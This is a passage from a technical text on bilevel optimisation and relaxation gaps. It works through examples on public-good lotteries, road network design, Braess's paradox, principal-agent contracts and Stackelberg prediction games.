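Since k is fixed, this is again affine in the prize, and so are the players' purchases. For the target of 2, k is 1/3 and the formula gives C = 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. The planner could search over the target, which is a single number, and solve one convex problem for each candidate value.

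Without the minimum prize, the capped problem has no best design. The planner can bring G arbitrarily close to 2.5 by shrinking the prize and adjusting the offsets, but cannot reach 2.5 with a positive prize.

The original problem has the same defect when no constraint keeps the prize away from zero. With offsets of 1.5 each, any prize R > 0 of one cent or less leads to G = 3, but with no prize the players go back to G = 1. There is therefore no smallest prize that gives G = 3. The supply constraint prevents this in the electricity study. In other cases the planner has to set a minimum prize.

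### When a player would rather deviate

The lottery's rules also have a gap when the prize is small. Suppose the offsets are 1.5 each and R = 1, so that each player should buy 2. If player 1 buys only 0.99, total sales are 2.99 and S − C is −0.01. Player 1's tickets minus the offset come to −0.51, so player 1's share is −0.51/−0.01 = 51 times the prize. The lottery still goes ahead because sales cover the prize. Kim and Zhu point out that S exceeds C in equilibrium, but here a single player can change that by buying less. Calling the lottery off whenever S is not greater than C, as well as when sales fall short of the prize, closes the gap. The extra condition matters only when R is below G*, because otherwise sales that cover the prize are never less than C.

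A player can also gain by getting the lottery called off. In equilibrium, player i's payoff is hᵢ(G*) − cᵢ, which is negative if the offset cᵢ exceeds hᵢ(G*). Suppose the players value the good at 3 ln(1 + G) and ln(1 + G). G* is still 3, but equal offsets of 1.5 leave the second player with 1.39 − 1.5 = −0.11. With R = 1, the first player buys 2.25. If the second buys nothing, sales fall short of the total offset of 3, the lottery is called off and the second player gets 0 instead of −0.11. The convex problem allows this design even though the design has no equilibrium at G*.

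The planner therefore has to add the linear constraint cᵢ ≤ hᵢ(G*) for every player. Kim and Zhu suggest an optional participation constraint of this kind, although their formula leaves out a factor of R. This constraint alone never rules out every design, since the benefits hᵢ(G*) add up to more than G*. Offsets of 2.25 and 0.75 satisfy it in this example.

Even then, taking part is not entirely voluntary. If player i buys nothing and the lottery goes ahead without them, they pay a fine of cᵢR/(R − sᵢ), where sᵢ is what they would have bought in equilibrium. This is more than cᵢ, their net cost of taking part. Morgan's raffle appeals to charities because it needs no power to tax, and a charity may have no way to collect such a fine.

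### What the planner has to know

The derivation assumes that players value a chance of winning at its expected value. Jindapon and Yang (2020), in *Free riders and the optimal prize in public-good funding lotteries*, show that Morgan's results change if players dislike risk. There may be no equilibrium that funds any of the public good unless enough players are only mildly risk-averse, and in a symmetric equilibrium the prize that raises the most money pays for too much of the good. The planner can avoid the risk by dividing the prize among the players in proportion to their shares instead of drawing a winner. This makes the payoffs in the model certain and leaves the formulas unchanged.

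The planner must also know every hᵢ, because the convex problem contains the numbers G* and hᵢ′(G*). If some hᵢ is not concave, for example because a bridge is worthless until it is nearly finished, Σhᵢ′(G) = 1 may have several solutions, and the players' equilibrium need not be unique.

Errors in the planner's estimates of the benefit functions affect the outcome less when the prize is large. Suppose the planner in the first example believes that each player values the good at 2.2 ln(1 + G), but the true value is 2 ln(1 + G). The planner computes G* = 3.4 instead of 3 and sets offsets that add up to 3.4. The players then provide almost exactly 3.4 if the prize is very small, 3.24 if R = 3, and 3.05 if R = 30. Kim and Zhu prove that the equilibrium amount always lies between the total offset and the true G*, and that it moves towards G* as the prize grows, provided everyone buys tickets.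 However, a planner who follows the objective R + αC makes the prize as small as the side constraints allow, which leaves the outcome most exposed to these errors.

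## When the equilibrium condition is simply dropped

A planner who can toll every road can work out the best routing of all the cars and then set tolls that make it an equilibrium. A planner who cannot set tolls, and decides only how much road to build, can still drop the equilibrium condition and solve the relaxation. But drivers may not follow the routes in that solution once the roads are open.

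The standard model for this situation is the continuous network design problem. The planner chooses a capacity zₑ ≥ 0 for each road e at a price of ℓₑ per unit. When the road carries traffic vₑ, it takes Sₑ(vₑ/zₑ) hours, where Sₑ is an increasing function, and a road without capacity is closed. If an hour of travel costs one unit of money, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ [vₑ · Sₑ(vₑ/zₑ) + ℓₑzₑ], where v is a Wardrop equilibrium for the capacities z.

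Traffic engineers often use the US Bureau of Public Roads formula for travel time, t(1 + b(v/z)⁴), where t is the time on an empty road. Transport researchers have worked on the problem since the late 1960s, mostly with methods that have no guarantee on the quality of the answer. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* describes the usual ones. Some estimate how the equilibrium shifts when capacities change a little, some replace the equilibrium with a simpler function, and some are general-purpose search heuristics.

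### Why the relaxation is easy

Without the equilibrium condition, the planner chooses both the traffic and the capacities. Let x = v/z be the traffic per unit of capacity on a road. The road's total cost is then

v · S(x) + ℓ · v/x = v · [S(x) + ℓ/x].

The best x, which we call u, minimises the expression in brackets and does not depend on v. The planner builds v/u units of capacity, and the road costs a fixed amount w = S(u) + ℓ/u per driver. If the number of drivers doubles, the planner builds twice the capacity and the travel time stays the same. For affine travel times S(x) = a + bx, u = √(ℓ/b) and w = a + 2√(bℓ).

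The problem no longer involves congestion, so the planner only has to send the traffic between each origin and destination along the route with the smallest sum of the w's. This takes one shortest-path computation per pair. In *Network Design Problem with Congestion Effects*, Marcotte (1983) showed this for convex travel times.

If all traffic has the same destination, the relaxation is exact. The cheapest routes from all the origins can then form a tree, and the planner builds capacity only on the roads of that tree. Every driver has exactly one open route, so nobody can switch and the flow is an equilibrium. The same argument works if all traffic has the same origin.

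### Drivers who cut through

With several origins and destinations, one group may use roads built for another as a shortcut. Suppose three town roads lead from A to B, from B to C and from C to D. Each takes v/z hours, and capacity costs 1 per unit. Each road carries one unit of local traffic that has no other route. Another unit drives from A to D, either through the town or on a bypass that takes 4 hours and where capacity costs almost nothing.

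Each town road costs the planner 2 per driver, 1 for the hour of travel and 1 for construction, so the local drivers cost 6. Through traffic costs 4 on the bypass and 6 in the town, so the planner sends it round the bypass, for a total of 10. Each town road gets one unit of capacity and takes one hour. The planner's comparison includes construction, but the drivers do not pay for it. The trip through the town takes them only 3 hours, so some of the through drivers leave the bypass.

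Charging the marginal-cost toll u · S′(u) would remove the difference by making the relaxed flow an equilibrium. The best u satisfies u²S′(u) = ℓ, so this toll equals ℓ/u, the construction cost per driver. The toll revenue would therefore exactly cover the cost of the capacity that the planner builds.

Without tolls, the planner can keep the through drivers out by building less. With a capacity of 3/4, each town road takes 4/3 hours, and the trip through the town takes 4 hours, which is no faster than the bypass. Each town road now costs 4/3 + 3/4 = 25/12 instead of 2, so the total is 10.25. This is the optimal value of the bilevel problem, because letting some through drivers into the town only adds to the cost. The relaxation gap is 0.25.

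### A network that encodes a formula

Gairing, Harks and Klimm (2017), in *Complexity and Approximation of the Continuous Network Design Problem*, proved that the problem is strongly NP-hard even with affine travel times. Their construction contains one copy of the town for each clause of a logical formula with ν variables and κ clauses of three literals each. Let ε be a small positive number.

1. For every literal and every clause there is a literal road, which takes v/z hours and has a capacity price of 1.
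2. Each variable has one unit of traffic with two possible routes. One route consists of the κ literal roads for the variable, and the other of the κ literal roads for its negation.
3. Each clause has one unit of traffic that can take its own clause road or a shortcut. The clause road takes 4 + v/z hours and has a capacity price of (ε/2)². The shortcut consists of the three literal roads that belong to the clause and its own literals.

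In the relaxation, a literal road costs 2 per driver, so each variable's traffic costs 2κ on either route. A clause road costs 4 + ε per driver, and each clause's traffic takes it because the shortcut would cost 6. The relaxed value is 2κν + (4 + ε)κ for every formula.

Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula. The planner sends each variable's traffic along the route of the literal that is *false*, builds one unit of capacity on each road of that route, and builds nothing on the route of the true literal. In the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", for example, if x₁ is true, the clause's road for x₁ is not built. Every clause has at least one true literal, so every shortcut is closed. Each driver then has only one open route, so the flow is an equilibrium, and its cost equals the relaxed value.

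If no assignment satisfies the formula, the cost is always higher. There are two cases.

- The drivers of some clause all take the shortcut. They cost at least 6 instead of 4 + ε, so the total is at least 2 − ε above the relaxed value.
- At least some drivers of every clause take the clause road. Then there must be a clause whose three literal roads each carry at least half a unit of variable traffic. Otherwise, we could make each literal true whose route carries less than half a unit, and this would satisfy every clause. Since some of this clause's drivers stay on the clause road, the shortcut must take at least 4 hours. The cheapest way to achieve this with half a unit on each road is a capacity of 3/8, which costs 2/3 + 3/8 = 25/24 per road instead of 1. The total is at least 1/8 above the relaxed value.

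The relaxation gap is therefore zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether the relaxation is exact is NP-hard. For example, with three variables and all eight clauses that contain each variable once, negated or not, every assignment violates exactly one clause. Ignoring ε, the relaxed value is 2 · 8 · 3 + 4 · 8 = 80. The true optimum is 80.25, because the planner has to defend one shortcut, as in the town.

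Gairing and colleagues also show that it is NP-hard to guarantee a cost within a factor of 1.000035 of the optimum. They use a variant of the construction in which each literal occurs in exactly two clauses, and the best cost rises by about 1/4 for every clause that has to remain unsatisfied. The result follows because it is hard to approximate the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. A similar construction works for two-way roads, with a different constant.

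### Lowering capacities until the relaxed flow is an equilibrium

Although exactness is hard to decide, the gap cannot be very large. Two simple repairs turn the relaxed solution into a feasible one with a guaranteed cost. In Marcotte's repair, the planner keeps the relaxed flow v* and narrows each road until its travel time equals its former marginal cost:

1. Solve the relaxation, and let x be the traffic per unit of capacity on a road.
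2. Find the factor γ between 0 and 1 for which S(x/γ) = S(x) + x · S′(x).
3. Multiply the road's capacity by γ.

The extra delay takes the place of the marginal-cost toll, which makes v* an equilibrium at the new capacities.

Since S′(x)x² = ℓ, a road's construction cost in the relaxation is v* · xS′(x). After the repair, drivers on the road spend v* · [S(x) + xS′(x)] hours in total, which equals the road's relaxed cost for travel and construction together. Construction adds a fraction γ of its former cost, so the repair at most doubles the relaxed cost.

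A sharper bound uses a number that describes how steeply travel times can rise. For a set 𝒮 of travel-time functions, let

μ(𝒮) = the largest possible value of γ · (1 − S(γx)/S(x)),

over all functions S in the set, all x ≥ 0 and all γ from 0 to 1. On a graph of S, draw the box with width x and height S(x). Then μ is the largest share of the box that a rectangle can cover if it starts at the top left corner and stays above the curve. For S(x) = x the expression is γ(1 − γ), which is largest at γ = 1/2, so μ = 1/4. Adding a constant to the travel time only lowers it, so μ is 1/4 for affine functions as well. The price of anarchy for travel times in 𝒮 is at most 1/(1 − μ), which gives the familiar 4/3.

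If we apply the definition of μ at the point x/γ, where the travel time is S(x) + xS′(x), it gives

γ · xS′(x) ≤ μ · [S(x) + xS′(x)].

The left side is the remaining construction cost per driver, and the bracket is the road's relaxed cost per driver. The repaired solution therefore costs at most 1 + μ times the relaxed value, and 1 + μ is 5/4 for affine travel times. The true optimum lies between these two costs, so the same factor bounds the relaxation gap.

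### Scaling all capacities by the same factor

Gairing and colleagues propose a second repair, in which the planner multiplies all the relaxed capacities by the same factor λ and lets the drivers settle into whatever equilibrium results. Let p be the share of travel in the relaxed cost, so that construction has the share 1 − p. After scaling, construction costs λ(1 − p) times the relaxed value. Travel costs at most p/(1 − μ/λ) times the relaxed value, by the argument that proves the price-of-anarchy bound. The sum is smallest at

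λ = μ + √(μp/(1 − p)),

and it is then (√p + √(μ(1 − p)))², which is never more than 1 + μ. Gairing and colleagues describe this step as a reduction of the capacities, but λ is above 1 when travel makes up most of the cost. With affine travel times, this happens when p is above 9/13, or about 0.69.

For affine travel times, both repairs have a worst-case bound of 5/4 times the relaxed value, but they reach it on different networks. The first repair's bound is 1 + (1 − p)/2, which is 5/4 at p = 1/2, the smallest share that travel can have, and falls as p rises. The bound for uniform scaling is 9/8 at p = 1/2 and reaches 5/4 only at p = 4/5. Both bounds equal 49/41, or about 1.195, at p = 25/41. A planner who calculates p and picks the repair with the better bound gets a total cost of at most 49/41 times the relaxed value.

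| Travel times | μ | Relaxed capacities, no repair | Either repair | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| affine or concave | 0.25 | 1.333 | 1.25 | 1.195 |
| polynomials up to degree 2 | 0.385 | 1.626 | 1.385 | 1.300 |
| polynomials up to degree 4 | 0.535 | 2.151 | 1.535 | 1.418 |
| any convex function | up to 1 | no guarantee | 2 | 1.8 |

The polynomials have non-negative coefficients, and the row for degree 4 covers the Bureau of Public Roads formula. The third column gives 1/(1 − μ), the guarantee for a planner who builds the relaxed capacities and does nothing else.

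These are worst-case bounds, so a method with a better bound can still do worse on a particular network. In the town example, travel makes up 7 of the relaxed cost of 10, so p = 0.7.

| Method in the town example | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Relaxation (not an equilibrium) | 10 |
| Best capacities | 10.25 |
| Relaxed capacities, no repair | 11 |
| Uniform scaling, λ = 1.014 | 11.04 |
| Lowering each capacity to an equilibrium | 11.5 |

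Marcotte's repair halves the capacity of every town road, so the trip through the town takes 6 hours, although 4 hours would be enough to keep the through drivers out. The rule still selects this repair because p is above 25/41, and the repair's guarantee is 1.15, against 1.23 for uniform scaling. Running both and keeping the result with the lower objective value takes little extra computation and gives 11.04.

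For affine travel times, the best possible guarantee lies between 1.000035 and 1.195. Neither bound seems to have improved by 2026, though there is work on related problems. *Approximating the Network Design Problem for Potential-Based Flows* (Klimm, Pfetsch and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for designing energy networks, such as hydrogen pipelines and electricity grids, where physical laws determine the flow. *Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* (2023) replaces the bilevel problem with a sequence of simpler models and tests them on the problem of adding capacity to Braess's network. As the number of steps in these models grows, their solutions approach those of two established algorithms, but the method has no guarantee of the kind in the table.

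### A fixed budget

Planners often have to improve an existing network on a fixed budget. Bhaskar, Ligett and Schulman (2013), in *The Network Improvement Problem for Equilibrium Routing*, study a version of this problem in which each road already has some capacity, the increase in its capacity is proportional to the money spent on it, and the planner minimises average travel time.

The existing capacity is free but limited, so the cost per driver depends on the traffic and the relaxation is no longer a shortest-path problem. The relaxation is still convex. Apart from a linear term, a road's total travel time has the form vⁿ⁺¹/zⁿ. If v and z change by small amounts dv and dz, the second-order change in this expression is a positive multiple of (dv − (v/z)dz)², which is never negative.

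The planner solves the relaxation, spends the money as that solution prescribes, and lets the drivers settle into an equilibrium. The objective value at this equilibrium is at most 1/(1 − μ) times the optimal value of the relaxation, a factor of 4/3 for affine travel times.

There is no room for a repair here, because the objective excludes construction costs, so the money saved by building less does not improve it. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that guaranteeing an approximation factor below 4/3 is NP-hard, even with one origin, one destination and an unlimited budget. Their proof has the same form as Cole and colleagues' proof for tolls that are not refunded to drivers, except that the planner pays to open inner roads that start closed, instead of closing roads with high tolls.

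In an earlier version of their paper, Gairing, Harks and Klimm (2013) obtain the same two results for a network that starts with no roads. Their hardness proof uses a separate budget for each road, and they leave open whether 4/3 is also the limit with a single overall budget.

Simple networks are easier. Suppose that a number of parallel roads join two places, and that road i takes v/cᵢ + bᵢ hours. If all of them carry traffic and total demand is d, everyone needs

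(d + Σcᵢbᵢ)/Σcᵢ

hours. Each cᵢ grows linearly with the money spent on road i, so this is a ratio of two linear functions, and such a ratio always has a minimum at a corner of the feasible set. At a corner, the planner spends the whole budget on one road. For example, let two units of traffic share one road that takes v hours and another that takes v + 1/2. The journey takes 1.25 hours. One more unit of capacity brings it down to 0.83 hours on the first road, to 1 hour on the second, and to 0.92 if the planner splits it evenly.

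Finding the best division of the budget is already weakly NP-hard when several such groups of parallel roads follow one another. On series-parallel networks in general, however, a polynomial-time algorithm can come as close to the optimum as we like. It searches a grid of possible flows and budgets. The flow it finds need not be an equilibrium, but on these networks the drivers' equilibrium is no slower.

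### Choosing which roads to remove

A planner can also improve an equilibrium by closing roads, as Braess's paradox shows. In this discrete problem, the travel-time functions are fixed and the planner only chooses which roads to keep. The relaxation doesn't help with this choice, because a planner who also routes the cars can leave a road empty instead of closing it.

With affine travel times, leaving every road open is within a factor of 4/3 of the best choice. Roughgarden proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P equals NP.

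With steeper travel times, the loss can be much larger. Suppose the congestible roads in Braess's network take v¹⁰ hours instead of v. Without the link, half the traffic takes each route, and the journey lasts 1 + (1/2)¹⁰ hours, or about 1.001. With the link, everyone uses both congestible roads and needs 2 hours. Roughgarden (2007) reports in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* that for every n there is a network with n junctions, one origin and one destination where closing n/2 − 1 roads divides the travel time by n/2.

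For networks with one origin and one destination, n/2 (rounded down) is also the worst case, so a planner who closes nothing is always within that factor of the optimum. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor, and so none can guarantee a constant factor for general travel times. The continuous problem has a guarantee of 9/5 for all convex travel times. It is easier to approximate because the planner pays for capacity. The relaxed solution contains no unused roads that could draw drivers away, and the planner can slow down a road by building less of it, which saves money.

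It is NP-hard to tell whether Braess's paradox occurs in a given network. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Detecting the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2016) gives a fast way to answer a weaker question, which is whether some combination of travel times and traffic could produce the paradox on a given road map. *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2026) addresses the same question for networks that change over time. If the paradox is impossible, the planner can keep every road. Even if it is possible, it may not occur at the actual travel times.

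## Conditions under which the gap is zero

Deciding whether the relaxation is exact is NP-hard in the road-capacity problem. Checking a relaxed solution we already have is much easier, and some kinds of problem always pass the check. In other problems, the relaxation that lets the leader control everything is far off, but a different convex problem gives the right answer.

### Checking the relaxed solution

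Suppose (x̂, ŷ) solves the leader-controls-all relaxation. We fix x̂ and solve the follower's problem once. If ŷ is one of the follower's best responses, the pair is feasible for the bilevel problem. No feasible pair can beat the relaxation's value, and this pair attains it, so the pair is optimal and the gap is zero. This check needs no convexity, as long as we solve both the relaxation and the follower's problem to global optimality. If ŷ is the follower's only best response, the result also holds under the pessimistic convention.

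A failed test still gives bounds on the true value. In the tent example with u = 0.7, the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.7, and the leader's actual objective value at x = 0.7 gives an upper bound of 0.2. The true value is 0.

A failed test does not prove that there is a gap, because the relaxation may have other solutions that pass. In the road network built from a logical formula, the relaxation can send each variable's traffic along either of two equally good routes. With ν variables this gives at least 2^ν relaxed solutions, of which perhaps only one is an equilibrium. Each is easy to check, but there are too many to check all of them.

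The test always succeeds if the leader minimises f(x, y) + h(x), where f is the follower's own objective, and the leader's constraints do not involve y. If another response gave a lower f at x̂, it would also lower the leader's objective, so (x̂, ŷ) would not solve the relaxation. For example, a planner who chose road capacities to minimise construction cost plus Beckmann's potential could ignore the equilibrium condition, because the drivers' equilibrium choices minimise that potential.

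The guarantee fails if the leader restricts the follower's choice. In the earlier example, both want y to be large, the follower faces y ≤ 1 + x and y ≤ 3 − x, and the leader must keep y ≤ 3/2. If x is also limited to values between 3/4 and 5/4, the relaxation still has the value 3/2, but the follower always chooses a y of at least 7/4, so the bilevel problem has no feasible point.

### Exactly opposed objectives

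When the follower wants the opposite of what the leader wants, the leader-controls-all relaxation is usually useless. The bilevel problem may still be convex itself. In this game the leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and the leader pays the follower the amount shown:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 1 |
| Down | 0 | 2 |

If the leader plays Up with probability p, the follower expects 3p from Left and 2 − p from Right. The leader therefore solves the linear program

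minimise t subject to 3p ≤ t, 2 − p ≤ t and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1,

which gives p = 1/2 and t = 3/2. A leader who also chose the column would pay nothing, so the relaxation gap is 3/2, yet one small linear program solves the bilevel problem exactly. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in such games it does not matter who commits first. Here, a follower who commits to Left with probability 1/4 also secures 3/2.

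In general, let the leader choose x from a convex set X to minimise φ(x, y), and the follower choose y from a convex set Y to maximise it. The leader therefore minimises v(x), the maximum of φ(x, y) over y in Y. If φ is convex in x for every y, then v is a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex. If φ is also concave in y, the follower's problem is convex and we can compute v(x) efficiently. Without that concavity, v is still convex, but computing v(x) at a single x can be NP-hard, as when the follower maximises a convex quadratic over a box.

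The argument fails if x changes what the follower is allowed to do. An example uses the two lines x and 1 − x, with x between 0.2 and 0.9.

- A follower who may choose *which* line counts gets max(x, 1 − x). This function is convex, and the leader's best choice is x = 1/2.
- A follower whose y has to stay below *both* lines gets min(x, 1 − x), which is the tent. The leader now has two local minima, 0.2 at the left end and 0.1 at the right end.

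With many tents and a constraint that links them, this becomes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

The difference comes from duality. In the subset-sum problem, x appears in the follower's limits, so minimising over x and the follower's multipliers together multiplies one by the other. If x appears only in the follower's objective, it moves to the dual's constraints, where it and the multipliers are in separate terms, so everything stays linear.

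Separate feasible sets do not guarantee a zero gap when the objectives are not opposed. Some authors call a bilevel problem "simple" when the follower's feasible set does not depend on x, but Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider the name misleading in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*. Even a single price in the follower's objective can make the problem NP-hard.

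### Replacing the agent's choice by its first-order condition

Economists have studied exactness longest in the theory of contracts. A principal hires an agent and cannot observe the agent's effort a, only the output z, which also depends on luck. The principal chooses a wage w(z) for every possible output. The agent's expected utility is E[u(w(z)) | a] − c(a), where u is the utility of money and c the cost of effort. The principal maximises expected output minus wages, subject to two conditions:

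- the agent gets at least as much utility as from the best outside offer, and
- the effort a maximises the agent's expected utility under the contract.

The second condition makes this a bilevel problem, with infinitely many alternative efforts to compare. The "first-order approach" replaces that condition with the requirement that the derivative of the agent's utility with respect to a is zero. Every optimal effort strictly inside the permitted range meets this requirement, but so do local maxima that are not global, local minima and some inflection points. The new problem is therefore a relaxation, with a larger feasible set. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, describes it this way and notes that the approach is generally invalid.

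The economist James Mirrlees gave the standard counterexample in 1975. The leader minimises (x − 2)² + (y − 1)², and the follower maximises

x·e^(−(y+1)²) + e^(−(y−1)²).

As a function of y, the follower's objective has one hump near y = −1 with a height of about x and another near y = 1 with a height of about 1. The follower therefore chooses a y near 1 if x is below 1 and a y near −1 if x is above 1. At x = 1, both y = 0.957 and y = −0.957 are optimal. The leader would like to reach (2, 1), but can't raise x above 1 without the follower switching to a y near −1. Under the optimistic convention, which breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the optimum is (1, 0.957), with an objective value of 1.002.

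The first-order condition holds at the top of both humps, so the relaxation allows the leader to raise x further and assume that y stays near 1. Its solution is about (1.99, 0.895), with a cost of 0.011. This solution fails the after-the-fact test, since at x = 1.99 the follower chooses y = −0.98 and the leader's cost is 3.92. Bai and colleagues point out that the true optimum is not even a stationary point of the relaxed problem.

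*A general solution method for moral hazard problems* (Ke and Ryan, 2018) gives an example where the relaxation picks a local minimum of the agent's utility. The principal maximises xy − 2y², and the agent chooses y between −2 and 2 to maximise −xy − (y² − 1)². The first-order approach gives (x, y) = (3/2, 1/2) and its mirror image (−3/2, −1/2), with a payoff of 1/4 for the principal. But at x = 3/2 the agent would choose y = −1.15, which leaves the principal with −4.38. The true optima are x = 0 with y = 1 or y = −1, where the principal gets −2. Adding the agent's second-order condition moves the relaxed solution to y = 0.58, but the agent would still gain by switching to −0.58.

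The same error can occur in games. In an example from *Pooling problems under perfect and imperfect competition* (2021), each of two players has an objective whose derivative in their own choice is 2x₁x₂. Every point where x₁ or x₂ is zero satisfies the first-order conditions, including (0, −1). There, player 1 minimises −x₁², which has no minimum, so the point is not an equilibrium.

### When stationarity is enough

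A stationary effort is optimal if the agent's utility is concave in effort. It only needs to be concave under the contract that the relaxation returns. Rogerson found two conditions on the distribution of output that guarantee this before the relaxation is solved. Let p(z|a) be the density of output at effort a, pₐ its derivative with respect to a, and P(z|a) the probability that output is at most z.

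- **Monotone likelihood ratio:** pₐ(z|a)/p(z|a) rises with z, so a higher output is stronger evidence of more effort.
- **Convexity of the distribution function:** P(z|a) is convex in a for every z, so the chance of exceeding any given output rises with effort at a decreasing rate.

The proof has three steps. With a risk-neutral principal, the wages in the relaxed solution satisfy

1/u′(w(z)) = λ + μ · pₐ(z|a)/p(z|a),

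where λ and μ are the multipliers of the outside-offer condition and the first-order condition. Under Rogerson's assumptions μ is positive, so the first condition makes the wage rise with output. The agent's utility from a rising wage is a base amount plus a bonus for each output level passed. The chance of passing level z is 1 − P(z|a), which the second condition makes concave in effort. The expected utility of the wage is then a sum of concave functions, and subtracting a convex cost of effort leaves it concave.

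The distribution P(z|a) = zᵃ, for outputs between 0 and 1, meets both conditions. The chance of exceeding 1/2 is 1/2 at effort 1, 3/4 at effort 2 and 7/8 at effort 3. The normal distribution with mean a fails the second condition. If a bonus requires an output three standard deviations above the current mean, the chance of earning it is 0.1 per cent. Raising effort by one, two and three standard deviations increases the chance to 2.3, 15.9 and 50 per cent, so the returns to effort increase. The agent's utility may then have two peaks, one at low effort and one at high effort.

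Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called Rogerson's convexity condition too restrictive and noted that Rogerson's conditions do not work if the principal observes more than one signal. His alternative also restricts the agent's utility function, so that the utility of the wage is increasing and concave in output. Such a function is a mixture of terms min(z, t), where z is output and t is a constant, and possibly a linear term. It is then enough that the expected value of each term is concave in effort. This holds when output is effort a plus normally distributed noise, because min(a + noise, t) is concave in a for every value of the noise. According to *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*, Rogerson's conditions correspond to first-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one lottery above another if everyone who prefers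 more money would choose it, and Jewitt's correspond to second-order dominance, which requires this only of people who also dislike risk.

Even Jewitt's argument fails if the wage cannot fall below zero. The contract then pays nothing up to some output and rises afterwards, so it is not concave at the kink. Azevedo and Wolff (2025) study such contracts in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*. In their main example, output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent has $50,000 of initial wealth and logarithmic utility. The first-order approach fails when the agent's outside offer is worth −$1,000 but is valid at every positive value they show, up to $50,000.

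An agent with a poor outside offer gets a contract that starts paying only near the intended effort, so the agent may do better by giving up. A better outside offer forces the principal to start paying at lower outputs, which makes the agent's utility more concave in effort. Azevedo and Wolff prove that the first-order approach is valid for every sufficiently good outside offer, under conditions on risk aversion and on the distribution of low outputs. The only exceptions to this pattern in their wider numerical tests come from Student's t-distribution, which can violate the condition on low outputs. Since effort is a single number, anyone can check a relaxed contract after the fact by plotting the agent's utility at every effort level.

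If the relaxed solution fails the test, we can add some of the missing constraints. Mirrlees proposed "no-jump" constraints, which require that the agent not prefer a particular alternative effort. In Ke and Ryan's example, the first-order condition and the no-jump constraints for y = 1 and y = −1 leave only the true optima. It is hard to know which alternatives matter. Ke and Ryan prove that, with a monotone likelihood ratio and some further assumptions, a single no-jump constraint is enough, and they find it by minimising over the alternative efforts. Bai and colleagues restrict the region instead. In Mirrlees's example, the first-order condition is equivalent to optimality when x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5, so the problem restricted to that region has the right solution. Choosing the region requires some knowledge of where the optimum is.

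### Hidden convexity in quadratic problems

Some problems that are not convex still have a zero duality gap. The main tool for proving this is the S-lemma, which concerns two quadratic functions f and g, neither of which has to be convex. If g is negative somewhere, then f(x) ≥ 0 at every point with g(x) ≤ 0 exactly when some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

f(x) + λg(x) ≥ 0 for all x.

Minimising a quadratic f subject to a quadratic constraint g ≤ 0 means finding the largest μ such that f − μ is non-negative wherever g ≤ 0. If g is negative somewhere, then by the S-lemma this holds exactly when f − μ + λg is non-negative everywhere for some λ ≥ 0. A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix of its coefficients has no negative eigenvalue. This condition is convex, so finding the largest μ is a semidefinite program in μ and λ.

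For example, the minimum of x − x² subject to x² ≤ 1 is −2, at x = −1. The multiplier 3/2 proves it, because

x − x² + 2 + (3/2)(x² − 1) = (x + 1)²/2,

which is never negative. If we add the constraint x ≥ 0, the minimum rises to 0, but the best bound that multipliers can prove is −1. Huy, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming*, use this example to show how the method can fail with a third function. With two quadratic functions, the pairs (f(x), g(x)), together with all pairs that are larger in either coordinate, always form a convex set. With three, the corresponding set need not be convex. Huy and colleagues give conditions under which it is, and these hold if the extra constraint is x ≤ 0 instead of x ≥ 0.

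The S-lemma solves a bilevel problem in which people manipulate the data that a statistician uses. An insurer predicts each customer's costs y as a weighted sum w·x of the data x that the customer reports. The customer knows the weights w and would prefer the prediction z. They report x̂ to minimise

(w·x̂ − z)² + γ|x̂ − x|²,

where γ measures how costly it is to misreport. The insurer chooses w to minimise the sum of squared errors on the reported data. The customer's problem is convex and has no constraints, so we can solve it by hand. The resulting prediction is

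w·x̂ = (w·x + αz)/(1 + α), with α = |w|²/γ.

It is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the customer's target, and larger weights w bring it closer to the target.

Take one customer with x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 and γ = 1. The prediction is w/(1 + w²), which is never above 1/2, so the smallest possible squared error is 1/4, at w = 1. The error is not convex in w. It falls from 1 at w = 0 to 1/4 and then rises back towards 1. But the identity

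(w − 1 − α)² − (1 + α)²/4 + (w² − α) = (2w − 1 − α)²/2 + (α − 1)²/4

proves that 1/4 is optimal. The right-hand side is never negative. When α = w², the last term on the left disappears, and dividing by (1 + α)² shows that the squared error is at least 1/4. A version of the S-lemma for equations guarantees that such a proof exists for any number of customers.

Bishop and co-workers, who introduced this model in 2020, solved about 30 semidefinite programs per problem to narrow down the optimal value. In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed that one is enough, and that it simplifies to a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that is much faster to solve. With 1,000 observations and 2,000 variables per observation, the repeated semidefinite programs took 7,496 seconds, the single one took 178 and the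 cone program took 0.37. The paper's reported speed-up of more than 20,000 times excludes the 0.41 seconds needed to prepare the cone program. Including that time reduces the speed-up to about 9,700 times.

The preparation becomes the bottleneck for larger problems. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid it by a change of variables that maps the weights to points on a sphere. In the one-customer example the sphere is a circle, with coordinates

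r = 2w/(1 + w²) and s = (w² − 1)/(1 + w²).

The squared error becomes (r/2 − 1)², which is smallest at r = 1 and s = 0, corresponding to w = 1. In general, the problem becomes ordinary least squares with the solution restricted to a sphere. This reformulation is exact if the insurer's problem has an optimal solution, but sometimes no finite weights are optimal. For example, if x = 0 and y = z = 1, the prediction is α/(1 + α), which approaches the true value as w grows but never reaches it.

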